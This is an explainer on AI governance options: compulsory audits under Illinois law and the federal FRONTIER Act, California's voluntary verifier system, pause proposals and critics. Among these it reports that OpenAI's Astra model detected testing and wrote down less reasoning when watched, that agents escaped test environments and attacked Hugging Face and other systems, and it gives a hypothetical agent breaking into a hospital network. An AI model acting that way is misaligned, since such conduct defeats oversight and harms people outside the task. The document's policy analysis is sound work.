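| Size test | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Auditor's question | Did the developer comply with Section 10, including its own framework? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
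| Frequency | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
| Auditor | A third party that the developer hires | A third party that the developer hires | A federally licensed IVO that the developer hires |
| Government access to the full report | No clear right | Unclear, because two clauses conflict | Yes, on request |
| Status in December 2026 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Bill | Bill |

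The yearly federal audit resembles the Illinois one and shares much of its wording. But a developer's framework would have to meet minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department, so the developer could not pass simply by promising very little. The federal size test also includes spending, so the audit would cover a company that spent billions on training but had few sales, which the Illinois audit would not.

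The IVO assessment does address safety itself, because the verifier would judge whether a very large developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessment would also cover the risk from models that the company uses only internally. The duty to be assessed would begin a year after the government first licensed a verifier with capacity to take on a client, so it would never begin if no suitable organisation obtained a licence.

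After a critical report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it intended to do, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was enough. The bill has penalties for refusing access or failing to respond, but none specifically for rejecting a recommendation. It leaves the rules on compulsory corrections to later regulations.

If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable 90-day periods. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it. The audit could therefore trigger a conditional pause for a single developer. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to be able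 to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing or enforcing new audit duties of their own on AI developers, which would probably end the Illinois audit before it began. Trahan has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Illinois Act already allows a developer to comply by following a federal law that the state has designated, provided that law's audit requirements are at least equivalent.

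None of this is federal law. The bill had 11 cosponsors in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, noted that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but on 4 December AP found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. President Trump has also resisted measures that might slow the industry.

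### Auditing without settled standards

AI auditors lack the long-established standards that accountants work from. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that designing tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know is still very hard, and that people disagree widely on the main risks. Illinois requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although none exist specifically for frontier AI. In the matching passage of the federal bill, the drafters replaced "standards" with "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods".

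The objection has limited force against a compliance audit. To check whether the safety team approved a model before its release, an auditor would examine records and interview people, as auditors in other industries routinely do. A vague framework would make this harder, but the auditor could also report that the framework is vague.

This problem is much more serious when assessing whether safeguards are adequate. Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce benefits worth $50 billion and thinks it could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. On a simple reading of the bill's definition, the model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. The expected loss is $10 billion at 1% and $100 billion at 10%, so the verdict depends on telling 1% from 10%, and there is no settled way to do that. The survey behind Anthropic's February report could not separate 1% from 45%.

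Supporters reply that standards will come from doing audits. Fathom argues that a market of competing verifiers would improve its methods faster than legislators could rewrite a statute. Under the bill, each licence applicant would propose its own methods, and the government would have to revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete. The "<1% chance" option that METR suggested for Anthropic's survey is a small example of how methods could improve, since any developer can now copy it.

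The history of financial auditing gives the reply some support. American securities laws made audits compulsory for many public companies in 1933 and 1934, when auditing standards were still thin. The profession did not tell auditors to routinely check stock in person until 1939, after the auditors of the drug company McKesson & Robbins had failed to notice that millions of dollars' worth of its recorded stock did not exist. The legal duty to audit therefore came before the standard and helped to produce it. But it took a large fraud to show what the auditors had been missing, and a comparable failure in frontier AI could kill people. This is a reason to start with compliance audits, which auditors can already do, and to give little weight to verdicts on adequacy until the methods behind them improve.

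## The case for voluntary audits by licensed verifiers

Under a voluntary system, the government licenses verifiers to check AI companies' safety claims, and each company decides whether to hire one. California adopted this approach in September 2026. Its supporters think that specialist verifiers will develop better methods than lawmakers could write into a statute, and that companies will pay for a credible check if it helps them win customers or defend against lawsuits.

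### Regulatory markets

The approach grew out of a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies legal systems for AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argued that governments lack the specialist knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. Under their proposal, governments would set required results and license private firms to achieve them. AI companies would choose among the licensed firms, which would compete on price and method. The government would monitor the firms' results and withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

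For example, a state might limit how much a model can improve an amateur's chances of making a dangerous germ. One verifier might have biologists spend weeks trying to get help from the model, while another might run thousands of automated tests every night. A company could pick the cheaper or less disruptive service as long as both kept the risk below the limit. If the automated tests turned out to miss important dangers, the state could stop accepting them without passing a new law.

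In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, governments would require companies to buy this service. A voluntary system keeps the licences and the competition but doesn't guarantee the verifiers any customers.

Fathom turned the idea into its plan for independent verification organizations (IVOs). It also sponsored California's SB 813, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 813* (2026). The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, told the committee that California needed standards from outside experts who could "nimbly adapt to evolving technology".

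A law that named particular tests could soon be out of date, as most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability were by the time of Opus 4.6. A verifier could replace outdated tests in weeks. Verifiers could also hire specialists whom a state agency would struggle to attract. Several verifiers could try different methods at once, so one bad choice would not affect the whole industry.

These are good reasons to let private specialists choose the methods, but they don't show that companies should be free to refuse an audit. The FRONTIER Act would also let licensed verifiers choose the methods, but it would require the largest developers to use a verifier.

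A better argument for a voluntary system is that few organisations can do this work yet. Requiring audits too early could leave companies waiting for an auditor or hiring a poor one, whereas a voluntary period would let verifiers gain experience first. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024. It said outside testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that industry and government should first build prototypes to learn what worked. Its position has since changed. The Assembly committee quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory third-party testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

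### How California's SB 813 works

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence rules. A legal guide on Mondaq describes California as the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. IVO status is an optional, higher grade for registered auditors. Developers can operate in California without hiring an IVO or having any audit.

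According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for IVOs and decide which applicants meet them. An applicant must show that it is qualified and describe the benchmarks, technologies and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. To develop the criteria, the agency will consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

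Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes any changes to its application details, its funding or its governance policies that bear on its independence. It doesn't have to include the IVO's findings about the companies it assessed. The IVO may redact the report on much the same terms as developers can redact their documents in New York.

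The Act therefore creates only part of a regulatory market. It provides for approved verifiers but sets no level of safety for them to achieve. The June 2026 version would have created a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for safety. Verifiers using the second set would have judged whether a system's level of risk was appropriate. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the duty to write standards. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed both changes. It argued that companies could use AI responsibly through their own impact assessments and risk management, without the problems it attributes to third-party audits.

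### A lawsuit with and without an audit

The main legal incentive in SB 813 applies to lawsuits over harm from an AI system. In these lawsuits, an audit conducted under a standard identified through the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that keeps a business's software up to date. The agent needs a password, breaks into a hospital's network to look for it, and causes $4 million in losses from cancelled operations. The hospital sues the developer in California. State law makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) rules out the defence that the AI acted autonomously, but the developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the break-in. Much of the case will therefore depend on whether the developer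 was careful enough.

Without an audit, the developer's engineers testify that they restricted the agent's network access and tested the restrictions. The hospital's lawyer points out that these witnesses work for the defendant. An expert hired by the hospital testifies that a careful developer would have blocked the route the agent used, and the jury has to decide whom to believe.

If a licensed verifier had examined the same restrictions eight months earlier under a recognised standard and found them sound, the developer would have evidence from outside the company that it had taken care. The hospital could still win, for instance by showing that the verifier examined an older version of the agent or never tested what it would do without a password.

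An audit could also help the hospital. If the verifier had warned the developer about that route and the developer had left it open, the report would be strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger. A company that expects bad findings therefore has a legal reason to avoid an audit, which is a weakness of any voluntary system.

Earlier drafts offered companies much more protection. Under the first, in March 2025, private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations would have certified AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described certification as granting civil immunity, and the law firm Pillsbury noted an exception for intentional misconduct. A later draft replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. The legislature then dropped the presumption.

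| Version of SB 813 | Legal effect | The hospital's position |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 draft | Certification is a defence to liability, except for intentional misconduct | Would probably lose, even with proof of carelessness |
| Later draft | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care | Could win, but would have to overcome the presumption |
| Act signed in September 2026 | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Must prove its case as usual and answer the audit |

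Mondaq calls the exact meaning of the final clause unclear. The state will no longer write its own standards, so the agency will have to identify existing ones before companies know which audits count. The clause also doesn't mention IVOs, so an audit by an ordinary registered auditor might count too, which would give a company less reason to pay for an IVO.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a federal agreement that also relies on voluntary audits. The companies promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and called it "morally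 binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord sets no legal penalty for a company that dismisses its auditor, though the company would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House.

Audits are voluntary under SB 813, but a public agency decides who qualifies as an independent verification organization (IVO) and can withdraw that status. This makes an IVO's report more credible than one from an auditor endorsed only by the company that hired it.

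### Whether companies would choose lenient verifiers

A company that chooses its own verifier has a reason to prefer an easy one. Suppose one verifier finds serious faults at eight out of ten clients and another at one out of ten. A developer with a launch date would rather hire the second, and the first may have to relax its tests to stay in business. In October, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) criticises the industry's reliance on assessors that companies select, and proposes a central body to accredit and fund independent evaluators.

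Under SB 813, an IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. This stops a company from paying extra for a good report, though the company could still switch to a more lenient IVO the following year.

The Act also requires the agency to set procedures for suspending or removing IVOs for conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, weak cybersecurity, failure to follow appropriate standards, or conduct that casts doubt on their competence or objectivity. An IVO that approved almost everyone might lose its status on the last ground. But the agency would have trouble spotting the pattern, because the yearly reports describe an IVO's methods and not its findings, and an IVO could report a respectable method but apply it leniently.

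According to the California Legislature's *SB 813*, the 2025 draft also let the state act if technology had made a verifier's methods obsolete or if a model the verifier had certified had caused significant harm. The final Act lists neither ground, although the agency could still treat outdated methods as a failure to follow appropriate standards.

Waiting for actual harm would be a slow way to detect verifiers that are too lenient about catastrophic risk. Suppose a lenient verifier approves a model with a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, while a strict one would have insisted on 0.2%. After five years, there is about a 90% chance that the lenient verifier's client has had no catastrophe. This is a problem for regulatory markets generally, because the government is supposed to judge verifiers by their results. For catastrophic risks, the government would have to examine the verifiers'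 work directly.

The limited legal protection in the final version of SB 813 gives developers less reason to choose a lenient verifier than the 2025 draft did. Under the draft, a certificate from a lenient verifier could have protected a developer as fully as one from a strict verifier. Under the final Act, the hospital's lawyer can show the jury how superficial the audit was. But weaker protection also gives companies less reason to be audited at all. A voluntary system needs a reward large enough to attract careless companies, and the larger the reward, the more those companies gain from finding a lenient verifier.

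### Executive Order N-9-26 and the November recommendations

Newsom began to look beyond the voluntary system nine days after he signed it. On 18 September, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and attacked outside systems, he issued the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that it brought forward the deadline for the IVO criteria to 1 May 2027; SB 813 had allowed until 1 January 2028. The order also asked state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether California should require:

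- on-site IVOs at frontier developers;
- outside verification of their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- an independently tested "kill switch" for shutting down a model in an emergency;
- reports on a wider range of incidents in which a developer loses control of an AI system.

Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that included the kill switch, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted.

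The agencies delivered their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on time, and Newsom presented it on 18 November. Hadfield was one of its four expert advisers. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require developers to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences if they lacked independence or expertise. As for on-site verifiers, UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a recommendation for ongoing assessments with enough access to the models. Verifiers would give state regulators their unredacted findings.

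That would be much closer to the market Hadfield and Clark proposed, with publicly set goals and guaranteed customers. It would also let the state compare verifiers' findings, which would make leniency easier to detect. The report suggests that California consider going further by having officials assign verifiers to companies. Companies could then no longer shop for a lenient verifier, but this would also remove much of the competition that was supposed to produce better methods. Verifiers could still compete for the state's approval, so methods might keep improving if officials could tell good work from bad.

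The report also recommends that developers show that they can shut down their models. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, state officials could order an immediate shutdown. UA.News reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.

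Other proposals would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The proposals will become binding only if the legislature passes them. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly on incident reporting and the shutdown power. He did not mention compulsory verification in the part of his statement quoted by CalMatters.

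## The case for pausing development first

Supporters of a pause start from the fact that nobody can yet show that AI systems much more capable than today's would be safe. An honest auditor could report only that their safety is unknown. Some of the harms that worry supporters, including human extinction, would be irreversible. Supporters conclude that developers should stop building more capable systems until someone can show that it is safe to continue.

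Supporters of a pause can point to OpenAI's release of its Astra model in September 2026. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it someone was reading the log. Both of the testers' main methods had become less reliable, and the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. A rule requiring proof of safety would have stopped the release, although this evidence doesn't show that Astra was dangerous.

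A pause would shift the burden of proof to developers, much as drug laws keep a new medicine off the market until its maker has tested it. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a pause in Congress, compares the industry to a driver who is racing towards a cliff and should brake instead of easing off the accelerator.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, the AI blogger thezvi argues that companies trying to build superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks) have no stable plan for keeping people in charge of it. The only better option he knows of is not to build it. If he is right, better audits would not solve the problem, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its plan but can't supply a plan that works.

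The case for a pause depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be, and on what researchers would learn during the pause. Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, and a two-year delay would cost the world $2 trillion in lost benefits. If two years of research were certain to reveal whether the system was dangerous, a pause would be worthwhile if the disaster would cost more than $20 trillion. If the research had only a one-in-four chance of revealing the danger, the disaster would have to cost more than $80 trillion. People who take the risk of extinction seriously will put the loss well above either figure. But if the research could reveal nothing, a temporary pause would delay the risk without reducing it.

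### The 2023 letter and the 2025 Statement

The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. The letter asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

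The letter also called for developers and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, and for independent experts to audit compliance with them. If the companies did not pause quickly, it called for governments to make them.

Aguirre (2024) recalled in *The Pause Letter* a year later that more than 30,000 people had signed the letter, but no general pause followed. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working towards more powerful models, and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

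The institute's next major appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, replaced the fixed term with conditions. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the statement a demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

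The Statement leaves developers free to train anything short of superintelligence. But it doesn't specify how to recognise a training run that might produce superintelligence, or who determines whether scientists agree. A minority of experts could keep the ban in place indefinitely by continuing to object, while a government that wanted to lift the ban could choose experts who favour lifting it.

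Public support is one of the Statement's conditions, so opinion polls are directly relevant. According to figures quoted under a forum post by plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, only 5% of respondents supported fast, unregulated development, and about 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe. Rodriguez cites a more recent finding that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. These results show broad unease, but they don't show that people would choose a pause over compulsory audits. Someone who wants proof of safety first might accept continued training if an independent examiner approved each step.

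### A draft treaty and a bill in Congress

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 setting out what an international ban might require. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Members would track AI chips and check how they were used. The limits would last until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe.

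The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. This ban is its most intrusive part, but a limit on computing power would soon lose its effect without it. If better training methods tripled every year what developers could get from each operation, after two years a training run at the legal limit would achieve what once took nine times as much computing power.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a domestic version in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and place a temporary pause on other advanced AI. Under the House bill, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune those systems, or deploy any they had not yet released.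 The pause would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. After that, companies would need the department's approval to release an advanced model.

The pause would give the government time to build an inspection system. That goal is easier to achieve than scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe, but it offers less assurance of safety, because an inspection department could be fully staffed and still have no reliable way to test AI systems for deception.

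A different problem with the permanent ban is its broad definition of superintelligence. According to the sponsors' summary, the term includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Most people use the word for something far beyond human ability, and a court might find that this definition covers models close to those already in use. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, so developers would need to know which systems the ban covered.

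Some employees at leading AI companies support Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill has not left committee. Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*), and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to make it a priority from the first day. Even with Democrats in control of Congress, the bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Trump has issued an executive order that rules out compulsory licences for new models.

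### Proposals to slow down without stopping

Many people inside the AI companies want the ability to slow development, which is a more modest request than a pause. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories want these tools to be ready in case they are needed and do not ask anyone to slow down now, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

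Anthropic had made a similar request in June, when it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' statement.

Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over large numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

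His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The plan puts embedded evaluators before slower development because companies are unlikely to slow down on a rival's promise alone. An evaluator inside the rival could confirm, for example, that the company had spent two months testing safeguards before it resumed training. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The second step needs government help, partly because competition law may forbid rival companies from agreeing to slow development.

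Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's stock market listing despite his concern. The comparison is weak because embedded evaluators, like voluntary auditors, depend on the company's invitation and cannot force it to slow down.

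Amodei partly addressed this objection on 30 November, when he proposed principles for a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, they include government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The company could keep using its older models for this work during the wait, so development would slow but not stop. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself.

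Another of Amodei's principles would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. Although Amodei opposes a pause, this is close to a conditional one, because a company that failed to meet a threshold would have to stop until it did. Casar still thinks the plan falls short because it doesn't ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

| Proposal | What stops | What starts it | How long | Who verifies | What ends it |
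|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Begins at once | At least six months | Not specified | The agreed period ends |
| 2025 Statement | Development of superintelligence | Begins at once | Open-ended | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | The treaty takes effect | Open-ended | Treaty members | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk |
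| Sanders–Casar bill | Development of advanced AI; superintelligence permanently | The bill becomes law | Until the department is ready | New federal department | Staff and rules are in place; no end to the superintelligence ban |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Left open | Left open | Tools still to be developed | Left open |
| Amodei's plan | Use of a new model to develop its successor | The company has a powerful new model | Possibly 60 to 90 days | Embedded evaluators | The wait ends and the company meets safety thresholds |

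### Pauses triggered by tests

Audits could also trigger pauses. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers stop certain work when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, and resume only when they meet safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. This would remove the failing company's fear of falling behind. It would also give every company a reason to press the auditor to pass every model, since any failure would interrupt its own work.

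AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a limit on risk, enforced by third-party assessors. Its example is a rule that companies must create less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. A 1% risk every month adds up to about 11% over a year, so the example is less strict than it sounds. A bigger problem is that nobody can yet measure such small probabilities, which the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would also face. The project says its proposal needs more preparation and may be hard to carry out well.

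Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. A supporter might mean a two-week wait or a strict ceiling on risk, which would affect a developer's plans very differently.

### What happens if rivals carry on

A company that pauses alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to companies that don't. Axios compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all slowed down but each gains by continuing. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI said in a 2025 update to its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

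A pause by one company also gains little time. If the leading developer stops for a year and its nearest rivals are four months behind, the rivals catch up after four months and have the most capable models for the next eight. The pause delays the frontier by four months at most, and it may leave less careful companies in the lead.

An agreed pause avoids this problem among the companies that join it, but the debate is then about those outside it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this is an objection to an American pause without China. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. He also thinks the American lead is large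 enough that even a pause without China would be manageable.

Amodei makes a similar assumption about the lead in proposing to pace AI development. He wants to protect that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those restrictions might allow time for a slowdown, but they also make it harder to persuade China to join one. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, while Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not limit training.

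The objection that rivals would keep developing AI is close to decisive against a pause by one company. How strong it is against an agreed pause depends on who signs and whether the signatories can check one another's computing power.

### Computing power that builds up during a pause

Leicht calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume in a worse position. This could happen if companies kept buying chips during a pause. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year. Without a pause, developers could train a model with twice today's computing power next year and look for faults in it before training one with four times as much the year after. After a two-year pause, they could go straight to the larger model.

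The objection applies mainly to an agreed pause. A company that paused alone might also save up computing power, but its next model would probably resemble ones its rivals had already released, so the model's abilities would surprise people less.

An agreement could deal with the problem by raising the limit in steps when the pause ends, or by restricting chips as well as training. Companies would also have less reason to buy chips for training if they did not know when they could use them, although they would still need chips to serve customers. The objection is therefore a better reason to end a pause gradually than to avoid starting one, unless the people in charge could not control how it ended.

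### Delayed benefits and the risk of a permanent halt

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If his forecast is right, an agreed pause of even one year could delay cures and lead to many deaths. Fewer people would die if only one company paused, because its rivals would continue the work.

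Rodriguez points out that people could keep using today's models during a pause, and argues that these could still transform science and medicine. That reduces the harm of a pause, but it doesn't help patients who will die without a discovery that only a more capable system could make. Supporters of a pause have to argue that the risk of losing everything outweighs those deaths. Many believe it does, but that depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well.

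A temporary halt could also become permanent. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a president or Congress could prolong the pause by understaffing the new department, whatever the evidence about safety. The halt proposed in the 2025 Statement could last even longer, since experts might never agree. Lawmakers could reduce this risk with an expiry date and a public vote on each renewal. The FRONTIER Act's time-limited suspension orders are one model for such a rule.

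For a single company, the danger is that the pause will end too soon. The company can resume development whenever it likes, and commercial pressure to do so will grow with each month that it waits.

### What researchers could learn during a pause

Amodei thinks the 2023 letter made little sense because researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their safety to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

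Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He offers this as a reason for pacing, but it also answers his own objection to a pause, because researchers now have plenty to study without a more capable model.

Researchers who study current models during a pause might still miss dangers that appear only in stronger systems. A method that catches today's models lying may fail on a model that lies better, and nobody can find out until such a model exists. If scientists insisted on direct evidence about superintelligence, the 2025 Statement's condition would be impossible to meet. The problem is worse for an agreed pause than for a pause by one company, which could still study its rivals' newer products, though not their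 internal workings.

The terms of a pause can also make safety work harder. According to The Standard, the House bill would bar companies from modifying or fine-tuning the systems it covers. Unless the bill makes an exception, a company that discovered a dangerous fault could not retrain the model to correct it. The treaty and the 2023 letter are more flexible because they limit the size or power of new models and allow work on smaller ones.

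Amodei's last reason for opposing a pause is that he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he holds this belief or how he would find out if he were wrong. This disagreement would remain even if every country joined the pause. Anyone who shares Amodei's confidence will see a long halt as a waste, but doubters will want to know what evidence would make Anthropic stop and who outside the company could check it.

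## The case against both compulsory audits and pauses

Some opponents of compulsory audits and pauses think the dangers are exaggerated. Others think that auditors aren't ready, that the rules would hurt small companies, or that beating China matters more. Few people make all four arguments, and two of the best-known critics of AI restrictions are in favor of audits.

### Protecting society where people use AI

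Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will spread gradually, like earlier technologies, and that people will stay in control of it. They call a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning the true risk may be zero and more research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

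In their view, no organisation would give an AI system an important job until it had done well in less important ones. A system that took instructions too literally would fail early, when it could do little damage. They see deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of other AI systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", their term for policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licences to build models or bans on releasing their weights. Many organisations already know how to train capable models, so governments would need harsher controls each time training became cheaper. Concentration also weakens security, because if thousands of products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms exploited flaws in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

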